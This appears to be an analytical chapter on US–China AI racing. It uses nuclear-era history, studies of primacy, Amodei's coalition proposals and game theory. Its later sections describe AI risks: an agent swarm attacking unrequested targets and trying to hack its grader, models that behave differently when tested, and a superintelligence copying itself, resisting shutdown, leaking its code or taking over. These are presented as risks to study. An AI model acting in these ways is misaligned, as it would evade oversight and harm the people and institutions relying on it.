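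AI resembles Snidal's two-state case in that American and Chinese companies make nearly all frontier models, but it differs greatly in other respects. An American ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China would achieve little if Dutch and Japanese firms sold China the machines instead, so Washington has had to persuade their governments to join in, and each of those governments has its own *k*.

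### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The nearest thing in history to a decisive strategic advantage was the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted four years, from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 to the first Soviet atomic test on 29 August 1949. The advantage was limited because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 a year after that. Technicians also had to assemble each one by hand before an aircraft could carry it.

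The United States did benefit from its atomic monopoly. Japan surrendered within a week of the second bomb, though Soviet troops invaded Japanese-held Manchuria the same day that bomb was dropped, and historians still argue over which mattered more. The bomb also made it easier to send soldiers home. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, while the Soviet Union kept the largest army in Europe.

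The bomb may have kept that army from marching west, but the Soviet Union had also just lost some 27 million people and had little desire for another great war. John Mueller, a political scientist, argued in the late 1980s that nuclear weapons were neither crucial to the stability of the postwar world nor a severe threat to it. If he is right, even the deterrent value of the monopoly was modest.

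The United States had less success using the bomb to make other states do what it wanted. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket and made no important concessions. Over the next three years communist governments took full control of Eastern Europe, ending with Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The most likely success was the Soviet withdrawal from Iran in the spring of 1946. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have never found it.

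In June 1948 Stalin blockaded the western half of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had destroyed Hiroshima, though these had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs. American and British transport planes supplied the city for eleven months until Stalin gave up. He never ordered the planes shot down, which is some evidence that he feared escalation. But the blockade failed because of the airlift, which a dominant state would not have needed.

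Even when only the United States had the bomb, it could not get the Soviet Union to agree to its plan for international control of atomic energy. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority and give up its own weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused. Some people then favoured using force, or at least threatening it, while the American monopoly lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

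Truman did not try, and his government had several reasons not to. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the offensive by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. A smaller attack on the Soviet atomic programme alone was hardly possible, because American intelligence had a poor idea of where the important plants were. Many officials also thought that a democracy should not start such a war, and voters had just been through a world war.

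The government also believed that it had more time. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A president who expects his advantage to last four more years has little reason to go to war immediately, and Truman learned that August had been the last month of the monopoly only after it had ended.

The American atomic monopoly spurred Stalin to speed up work on a Soviet bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief, which drew on designs that spies had taken from Los Alamos. By Dahl's measure, American power over the Soviet atomic programme may well have been negative, because the monopoly pushed Stalin to do the opposite of what Washington wanted.

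### What nuclear superiority bought

After 1949 the United States kept a large lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons until the late 1960s. By 1974 the two arsenals were nearly equal. At a press conference in Moscow that July, after exhausting arms talks, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He asked what anyone could do with it when both sides had so many weapons.

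Five years later Kissinger told a Senate committee that he regretted the remark and said he had made it out of fatigue and exasperation. He warned that if the United States dropped out of the race, a younger group of Soviet leaders would eventually work out what to do with superiority. The National Institute for Public Policy, which has reprinted both statements, interprets this as a change in his view, from thinking superiority was meaningless to thinking it had been valuable.

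That reading is only partly right. Kissinger spoke to the senators mainly about the danger of being behind, and a state can avoid being behind without being ahead. He made his stronger point in a speech in Brussels the same year, when he said that American strategy had depended heavily, perhaps entirely, on superior nuclear forces. NATO, the Western alliance, was weaker than the Soviet Union on the ground in Europe and relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first. Such a threat is easier to believe from a country that is well ahead. So superiority had a specific use, which was to protect allies that ordinary forces could not.

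Paul Nitze was among those who answered Kissinger's question at the time. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, he drew on his experience negotiating for the United States at the same arms talks. If superiority is meaningless, he asked, how much inferiority should the United States accept? He also objected to counting warheads in storage, since only those that would survive an attack and reach their targets matter. And he reported Huntington's idea, relevant to any race, that the risk of war would be greatest if the Soviet Union gained clear superiority and the United States then set out to catch up.

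A younger Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did take office in 1985, aged 54. The Soviet Union then had more warheads in total than the United States, and he spent much of his time negotiating to reduce them. In 1991 his country broke up with its arsenal intact. This suggests that warheads were a poor guide to which side was winning, though it doesn't refute Kissinger, because the United States had not dropped out of the race.

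Political scientists have since tried to answer the question with statistics. Two studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached conflicting conclusions. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more warheads usually does better in a crisis. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons do not help a state get its way through threats.

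| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, 1945 to 2001, giving 52 observations | More than 200 threats by states with and without nuclear weapons, 1918 to 2001 |
| Comparison | The state with more warheads against the state with fewer | States that had nuclear weapons against states that did not |
| Success | The state achieved its basic aims in the crisis | The target gave in to a demand without a large-scale use of force |
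| Success rates | 54 per cent with superiority, 15 per cent without | About 20 per cent with nuclear weapons, about 32 per cent without |

Kroenig's explanation starts from the same idea as Fearon's auction of risk. A state with more warheads expects to suffer somewhat less if war comes, so it can accept a greater risk of war. Sechser and Fuhrmann think that a compellent threat works best when the state making it could simply take what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons allow neither, because a bomb cannot seize a province without wrecking it, and using one would make most of the world hostile. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude from the gap between 20 and 32 per cent only that nuclear weapons give no detectable advantage, not that they make threats less effective.

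Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies ask different questions. Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other, while many of the targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study had no nuclear weapons. They also define success differently. If a state with a large arsenal deterred an attack on an ally, Kroenig could count this as a win because the state achieved its aim. Sechser and Fuhrmann would exclude it because the state had only prevented an action and had not made anyone change course. Both results could therefore be true if nuclear superiority helps a state keep what it has but does little to help it take more.

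Kroenig's sample is also smaller than its 52 observations suggest, because it counts each of 26 pairs of opponents twice, once from each side. The state with more nuclear weapons won in 14 of the 26. Reclassifying three of those wins would cut its success rate from 54 to 42 per cent. Nuclear superiority is hard to separate from conventional strength, although Kroenig tries to control for the latter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but it also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean. Six of President Kennedy's advisers wrote twenty years later that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor.

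The other study has the opposite weakness. If a small country gives a nuclear power what it wants before anyone makes a threat, the data include no threat. The demands they do include may be the ones that targets had already decided to resist. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but no correction can fully account for threats that nobody made.

Their question about compellence is more relevant to dominance. Kroenig's result is more reassuring to a government that wants an AI lead to protect Taiwan or Japan.

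### Whether American primacy paid after 1991

For about two decades after the Soviet collapse, no other state came near the United States in power, and Walt credited this position with making Americans safer, the world calmer and trade freer. He argued that states often stumble into war when they are close enough in strength for both to think they could win. When one state is far ahead, it has no need to fight and the others do not dare. The roughly 200,000 American troops in Europe and Asia also made countries there less worried about their neighbours.

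This kind of calm depends on everyone being able to see who is ahead, which is much harder with AI than with aircraft carriers. An AI lead of the same actual size might therefore do much less to discourage a challenger.

Walt also noticed that safety made Americans lose interest in using their power. When a 1998 poll asked them to name the country's main foreign policy problems, the most common answer was "Don't know". The United States had left Somalia after losing 18 soldiers and had stayed out of Rwanda.

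Scholars have examined the claim about prosperity most closely. *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (Drezner 2013) looks at three ways military primacy might make a country richer. One is by attracting investors who want to put their money where it is safest. Drezner found that investors do respond to military strength, but only up to a point well short of primacy. Switzerland, for example, attracts plenty of foreign capital without being a major military power.

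Allies might also give economic favours in return for protection, for example by accepting worse terms of trade. South Korea signed trade agreements with both the United States, which keeps thousands of troops there, and the European Union, which keeps none. If protection brought such favours, the United States should have got the better deal. In a passage from his article quoted by the American magazine Reason (2013), Drezner reports that the United States and the EU each got better terms on the exports they cared about most, and that the agreements were otherwise much alike. He did find that security ties brought economic favours during the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, but that the link weakened once there was only one.

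The remaining possibility is that a supreme military power keeps the peace and the sea lanes open, so everyone trades more. Drezner thought the evidence for this was stronger than for the other two, but that military power played only a supporting part. According to CIMSEC's *Does Seapower Pay?*, written by a US naval officer, Drezner suggested that armed guards on merchant ships may have done more than navies to defeat Somali pirates, and observed that China was behaving more aggressively towards its neighbours despite American strength in the Pacific. He concluded that military primacy brings large economic benefits only alongside economic primacy, and he recommended cutting the defence budget and investing in growth.

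Richard Maass and Carla Norrlof saw clear economic benefits in their replies to Drezner in *Correspondence* (2014). According to the Rising Powers Initiative, these include freer trade, foreign investment, a currency that other countries hold in reserve, more bargaining power and direct contributions from other states. Norrlof's earlier book, *America's Global Advantage* (2010), set out how some of this might work. The United States used military means to keep European powers out of the western hemisphere, which widened the area where people used dollars and so helped make the dollar the world's main currency. Military protection also made foreign investments less risky and gave allies an interest in keeping the United States dominant.

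The dollar is probably the most valuable item on the list, because foreign demand for it lets the American government borrow more cheaply. Research described by Columbia Business School supports Norrlof. Its co-author Pierre Yared argues that people who want a safe store of value in a catastrophe need one issued by a government likely to win a war. However, a reader discussing Drezner's article online pointed out that the dollar was already becoming a reserve currency in the 1920s, when the American economy was strong but Britain had much more military power.

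The two sides disagree partly about what it means to measure the value of military primacy. Drezner tries to isolate what it adds when a country already has a strong economy. Norrlof argues that military and economic strength built each other up over more than a century, which makes that separation look artificial. Both can be right, but only Drezner's question helps a government decide whether to spend more on one kind of strength today. A later analysis, presented by the MIT Security Studies Program in *Does the U.S. Economy Benefit from U.S. Alliances and Forward Military Presence?*, reached a conclusion between theirs. It found that alliances increase American trade in manufactured goods and modestly benefit the economy as a whole.

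The Trump administration has considered charging its allies for American protection and access to the trading system. Stephen Miran, one of Trump's economic advisers, wanted them to start paying their "fair share", which Phenomenal World (2025) describes as an attempt to monetise primacy. If Drezner is right about the Cold War, the timing is better than it would have been in the 1990s, because allies who fear China have more reason to pay. The strongest state may therefore collect more money when it has a strong rival. But the administration has also put tariffs on many of the same countries and cast doubt on its commitment to NATO, which makes the protection worth less to them.

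### How far these cases apply to AI

None of these cases involves a state as far ahead as Aschenbrenner imagines. A country whose AI did a century of military research in ten years would have a bigger advantage than the United States had in 1949 or 1999, and nobody can extrapolate to that from 26 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises. The record is a better guide to a lead of months or a few years over a rival that has nuclear weapons and good AI. In situations like that, the strongest state has deterred attacks and protected its friends fairly well, but has rarely made another great power give up something it valued.

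Almost all of the evidence also comes from one country, the United States, which had an ocean on either side, a huge home market and allies who mostly wanted its troops to stay. Separating the benefits of primacy from those these advantages would have brought anyway is difficult, and predicting what China would gain from the same position is harder still.

Advocates of racing can draw a better argument from Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation than from the nuclear record. They think nuclear threats fail because the weapons cannot seize what is in dispute and using them would have severe consequences for the state that did. AI might avoid both problems. A fleet of autonomous boats and drones could seize an island, and a cyberattack could shut a port for a week without killing anyone. If AI let a state carry out such threats without serious consequences for itself, their theory predicts that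 it would be a better tool of compellence than nuclear weapons, particularly against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons of their own. China's nuclear forces would still limit how much another state could demand of it.

Either side could also cite Drezner's findings. He found that military primacy brings economic benefits when it comes with economic primacy, and a large enough lead in AI might produce both. A smaller lead might give a country better weapons while its companies ran cheap foreign models, and in that case his results give little reason to expect an economic return.

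Any plan to use a lead before it runs out also needs an estimate of how long the lead will last. In 1949, American intelligence was wrong by about four years about when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, even though the United States already understood completely how the weapon worked. In 2026, estimates of the American lead in AI ranged from a few months to nine months, and they changed within a single autumn.

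## What a winner would do with the advantage, and who would hold it

A government that knew exactly how long its lead would last would still have to decide what to do with it. The writer Gwern Branwen challenged advocates of racing on this point in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024). Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China, or two years at most, and Xi Jinping sees that it works, declares a national emergency and starts a crash programme. For a year the United States has millions of AGIs that can do "stuff", and Gwern asks what the stuff would be.

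One popular answer is that the winner would ask its AGIs for a plan. Gwern calls this unserious, because a clever adviser can't help a government that already knows which plans would work but is unwilling to carry any of them out. This objection doesn't settle the matter, since an AI far better than people at strategy might find a plan nobody has thought of. But a government that raced for this reason would be accepting the risks of a race before it had seen the plan.

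The winner's known options are to conquer or disarm the rival, force it to stop its AI programme, make a deal with it, stay ahead of it indefinitely, or use the time gained by its lead to make AI safe.

### Conquest and disarmament

Conquering China, or taking away its weapons, would end the race for good. It would require AI that could defeat China's nuclear forces, and after a conquest somebody would have to govern 1.4 billion people. The winner would also have very little time. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 needed more than five months just to assemble its forces, even though it already had the weapons. A winner with a one-year lead would have to design new weapons, build them in large numbers and move them into place before China's own AGI began to do the same.

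Mateusz argues in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, that an advantage is also of little use for conquest unless its holder can impose its will "with acceptable moral costs". The example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, a few hundred at most, have stone-age technology and still keep outsiders away. India could quickly take the island if it were willing to kill people for it, so the example shows India's restraint more than any weakness. But a plan that depends on a democracy abandoning such restraint is a poor one. Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow immediately, which might in theory have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but was never going to happen.

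The Action Plan sets out to achieve dominance, but it contains no proposal to conquer or disarm anyone.

### Forcing others to stop

A winner could leave China's government in place and attack only its AI programme. Amadori and colleagues point out that stopping every other programme, by force or threats, would make the winner's position permanent. Gwern's options include a huge hacking campaign against Chinese AI projects, and a United Nations ban on rival AGIs backed by air strikes from American carriers. China could veto the ban in the Security Council, and the strikes would hit the mainland of a nuclear-armed state.

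Hacking would be less provocative. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Mateusz notes that it took several years to prepare. Much of the work was gathering intelligence and creating the conditions for the code to do damage, which would be harder for AI to learn than writing the code because there is less data to train on. China's engineers are more numerous and better educated than Iran's, and they would be expecting an attack. The winner would also have to keep attacking successfully, because China could recover as Iran did when it replaced its centrifuges. If each operation set China back by six months, the winner would need two a year, against defenders who had learned from the last one.

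Mateusz doubts that the United States would order an attack of either kind, because it did not bomb the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s. Yet Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Democracies do attack weapons programmes when they think they can bear the retaliation, but China's retaliation could include nuclear weapons. So far Washington has relied on export controls, which may slow China's programme but have not stopped it.

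Mateusz concludes that if the United States is unwilling to use its advantage in any of these ways, there is no point in racing for it. An advocate might answer that the plans exist but are secret. Mateusz finds this hard to believe because advocates have called publicly for a Manhattan Project, and the original was secret. The conclusion is still too strong, since a country may want the lead only to keep its rival from having it, which requires no attack. But anyone who promises dominance cannot use this defence.

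### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner prefers a deal with China. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposes that the United States approach China once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to agree because it would know that it could not win.

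The two countries could make this deal only in the short period after China becomes convinced that it is losing and before it catches up or tries something desperate. China would also find the deal harder to trust as the United States grew stronger. If the United States could overthrow the Chinese government at little risk, only an American promise would protect that government, and the next president might not keep it. The Soviet Union, unwilling to rely on American good faith, rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. China could accept the promise more easily if it kept a working nuclear deterrent, but then the United States would not have the overwhelming advantage that Aschenbrenner expects to make China negotiate.

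### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The fullest answer to Gwern's question came from Dario Amodei, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", and Mateusz quotes the passage at length. It has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
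2. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers a share in the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy.
4. Its worst adversaries become isolated and find that they are better off taking the same bargain. They give up competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

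The proposal has merit because Amodei says what the lead is for, does not rely on conquest, and gives adversaries something to gain by agreeing. He compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully.

That comparison also suggests how the plan could go wrong. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. The coalition could share AI more safely by keeping the models on its own servers, but its partners would then depend on it completely and might not like the terms. Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and France and China did not join until 1992. A temporary lead in AI might end long before the last adversary was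 persuaded to cooperate.

Mateusz argues that the plan works only if China cannot catch up once the coalition cuts it off from chips, which is doubtful in the long run. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. He describes the contest, in words that Mateusz quotes, as "not an arms race but a suicide race", because both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line, since neither could control what it had built. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, accepts that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

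China might also reject the terms. Aschenbrenner would leave its political system alone, while Amodei's coalition exists partly to promote democracy. The Chinese Communist Party could reasonably fear that it would lose power by joining, and new medicines and faster growth might not make up for that. A bargain that threatened the Party less would probably have a better chance, but it would achieve less of what Amodei hopes for.

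Amodei has since restated the plan several times. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, a more modest aim than getting them to stop competing. He also rejected the idea that America wins by selling its technology everywhere, comparing chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

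That June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave the coalition more detailed rules. Members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression. Ideally the whole world would join. If not, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed outside. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", though some governments would see the rule against repression as a limit on that authority. Amodei also wrote that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. At the end of 2026 the United States was ahead by less than a year.

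In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", on slowing AI down. Amodei still wants the United States to keep its lead. But under the 2024 plan, adversaries would come to terms after they had lost, and he now wants to seek an agreement while they are still competing.

The United States has carried out part of the first step, since some of its allies have joined its export controls. But the Action Plan calls for American dominance and describes allies mainly as customers for American technology.

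### Staying ahead

A winner could also do nothing with its lead. Gwern describes this as enjoying growth of 10 per cent or more for a year, until China deploys its own AGI. That growth would be valuable, since ten per cent of American output is about $3 trillion and the economy would still be larger after China caught up. But most of the gain would come from having AGI at all, and the United States could have it without being first.

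This is the option the United States has most clearly adopted, since its official policy is to "sustain and enhance" its dominance. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) likewise calls it essential that the United States and its allies "stay ahead" of authoritarian governments, because AI could soon help those governments repress their citizens and change the balance of power.

A country that wants to stay ahead indefinitely has to succeed every year. If it had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its lead in any one year, it would have a 35 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years and a 12 per cent chance of keeping it for twenty. Recursive self-improvement might raise the odds as the lead grew, but until then the country would have to go on spending on data centres, policing chip exports and guarding its laboratories under each new president. It would also find it hard to use its lead for anything other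 than staying ahead, because slowing down for any reason would put the lead at risk.

### Spending the lead on safety

In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, for example by doing extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. A laboratory 12 months ahead of its rival could spend nine months testing a worrying model and still be in front, while one that is only a week ahead might lose first place if it stopped to run tests.

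Whether that is long enough depends on how hard the problem is. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Barnett and Scher think that reaching the necessary understanding could take decades of research. If they are right, a one-year lead would make little difference.

A national lead may also give AI developers no extra time. If three American laboratories are a few weeks apart, none of them can stop for nine months without falling behind the others, however far behind China is, unless the government makes them all stop or allows them to agree to stop. The Action Plan supports research on making AI easier to understand and control, but it does not say that the United States would give up any of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether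 superintelligence would be aligned.

### Who "we" would be

Some people say privately that "you" would use the advantage in one of these ways. Gwern also asked them who this "you" is, and why the plan would survive changes in politics and technology. If America won, the advantage could end up with the American government acting under its laws, as people usually imagine, but it could also end up with a few officials, a company or the AI itself.

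Laws restrain a government partly because it needs many people to carry out its orders, and some of them will refuse. Such refusals helped produce the events of 1991 that Amodei has in mind when he hopes for an "eternal 1991". When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government that August, the elite KGB unit they expected to storm the Russian parliament refused.

AI could remove this protection, as Amodei himself argues. Autocrats today need people to carry out repression, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Drones and surveillance systems would have no such limits unless somebody built them in. Because these systems need so few people to run them, officials in a democracy could also use them to get around the safeguards that stop armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there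 would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Suppose that an illegal seizure of power needs the help of 1,000 people, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the plot has about a one in 23,000 chance of succeeding. If AI cuts the number of people needed to 20, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since most people look at what others are doing, and coups have succeeded with thousands of participants. Even so, a smaller group makes it easier for the plotters to choose only loyal people.

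AI that replaced officials would have a similar effect. A tax inspector or a prosecutor can leak an improper order, resign over it or work slowly. A government whose files and payments ran on obedient AI would no longer face those small obstacles. It could also find its opponents sooner. Amodei points out that recording everything people say in public would probably be constitutional in the United States. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so much speech, but AI could use it to work out the loyalties of most citizens.

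The danger grows with the size of the advantage. A government with a decisive strategic advantage would have no foreign rival to fear, so other countries could do little to help its opponents at home. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the hazards of a US national AI project, and they rate the project's risk of locking in a bad political order as high. According to Scribner, Trump said in September 2026 that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. That might reassure people who trust the current president, but the advantage would pass to whoever came next, or tempt a president to stay in power indefinitely.

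Defenders of a democratic lead reply that a lawful state can bind itself in advance. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons must obey court orders and legislation as well as commanders, perhaps with an off switch controlled by judges or a legal review panel. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying the data that citizens share with private companies. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

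These rules would be much easier to pass before a victory than after it, because no faction would yet know who would hold the advantage. It is less certain that the winner would obey them. A president who controlled the drones could ignore a statute that only the drones could enforce. Rules that engineers build into the machines, and that several branches of government can check, are therefore more promising than statutes alone. But Congress would have to act soon, and a government rushing to win has a reason to delay.

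### A company as the winner

American companies, not the government, build and run the country's leading AI models. Amodei ranks companies fourth in his list of who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He runs one of these companies, so he has an interest in ranking them low, though he says they need close scrutiny. The companies have the data centres, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users whose opinions they could try to shape, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei cites the East India Company as a business that took on some qualities of a state.

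Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, is inadequate for governing AI companies. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold it to its mission. Such arrangements may restrain a company in normal times, but nobody has tested one on a company more powerful than the courts that would enforce it.

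In November 2026 Amodei wrote that a constant theme of his essays was the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that AI companies are racing to build machines that would replace people, and that "no one voted for this". Voters did not directly approve the internet or many other technologies either, but few of the inventors expected their work to determine who would hold power in the world.

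### When nobody controls the winner's AI

Finally, the AI itself could hold the advantage. Rendall and colleagues call this the third risk of a race. Earlier arms races also carried the other two, losing to a rival and starting a war, but no earlier weapon could have had aims of its own. A state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could end international anarchy by placing itself above all other states. If it lost control of the superintelligence, the AI might take that position instead.

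The case for racing makes this harder to dismiss, because its own assumptions lead to the same place:

1. An AI lead brings dominance only if the AI can overcome a nuclear-armed state that is doing all it can to resist.
2. An AI that can do that can probably also overcome the state that built it.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such an AI would pursue the goals its builders intend.

Therefore a state that wins the race may not be the one that dominates afterwards.

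Bauschard's second step is to ask why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant, we should assume that the United States would still control it. An advocate could answer that an AI may be excellent at breaking other people's defences and still obey its owner, as a guard dog does. That is true, but whether the AI obeys would then depend on how it was trained.

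Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to worry about how an AI is trained. Designers may specify the wrong goal. They can reward an AI for what it does, but they mostly cannot see why it does it, and it may behave differently outside the laboratory. Current models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. An AI could do harm without being conscious or hostile, simply by seeking resources that people need.

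Some of this has already happened on a small scale. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minor, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He says milder incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own.

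It might be impossible to switch off a superintelligence. It could achieve almost any goal better if it kept running, so it would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of stopping it. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A defeated rival would be an obvious recipient.

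Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is certain. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That falls far short of agreement that such an AI would succeed in taking power, but it is more than enough doubt to undermine any plan that assumes AI will stay under control.

People might also hand over control without a struggle. Amadori and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI gradually replaces people in government and business until no person is really in charge. A winner who answered Gwern by asking the AGIs for one plan after another would have begun to hand over control in this way. Axios reported in November that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI. In the reply Lovely quotes, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted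 to surrender human free will.

### Whether a careful leader would be safer

Some advocates of racing accept all this and think it strengthens their case. They argue that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be a careful developer with a year's lead, because two developers a week apart will both skip their tests. The ratings in Barnett and Scher's report give this argument a little support. Barnett and Scher oppose a US national project and rate its risk of losing control as high, but they give the same rating to the present arrangement of competing companies. They think a single project would reduce misuse by terrorists and others, and could apply safeguards centrally. But they rate its risk of war as high, compared with medium for the present arrangement.

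Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes too much. China would have to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and then give way to American threats or let itself be disarmed with acceptable losses. American leaders would have to care enough about safety to use up their lead on it. An American monopoly could protect the world from a foreign dictator but still produce a dictator in the United States. Success might also be dangerous, since people who had controlled AGI for a few years could become complacent, as people have about nuclear weapons.

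Even a leader as careful as its supporters hope could be endangered by a rival that loses control of its AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its own AI under control, and that a rival hurrying to catch up has a 70 per cent chance. The chance that both succeed is only about 67 per cent. If the leader shared its safety methods and so raised the rival's chance to 90 per cent, the chance that both succeed would rise to about 86 per cent. A leader's superintelligence might be able to contain a rival's rogue one, but if it can't, the leader still has to stop its rival or help it keep its AI under control.

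Rendall and colleagues favour helping rivals with AI safety, because no country gains if another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The leader in AI could share its safety research in the same way, even before winning the race, provided that the research did not also make the rival's models more capable.

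## Weighing the prize against the costs of racing for it

Whether a country should race depends partly on what its rival will do, and the rival faces the same choice. Game theorists study such situations by listing what each side gets from every combination of choices. For AI, the value placed on winning can decide whether two countries are stuck in a race or could both stay out of it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, then revise its payoffs in three steps to reflect their own view. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and its rival's are the mirror image.

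| What the payoffs include | Both hold back | This state races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The shared risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A smaller prize as well | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gains from cooperation as well | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If both states race, shared risks such as war and loss of control lower each state's payoff from 2 to 1, but they don't change either state's choice. A state still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So a state can agree that a race would be dangerous for everyone and still have a reason to race.

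Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, so they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, since neither state can gain by abandoning it alone. But racing is still never worse than restraint, because both yield 3 if the rival holds back, while racing yields 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A state with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race.

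Only the last row changes this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 5, because states that cooperate can make AI safer and war less likely. A state that expects its rival to hold back now loses 2 by racing. The game becomes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of the numbers, so the one-in-three threshold is an illustration.

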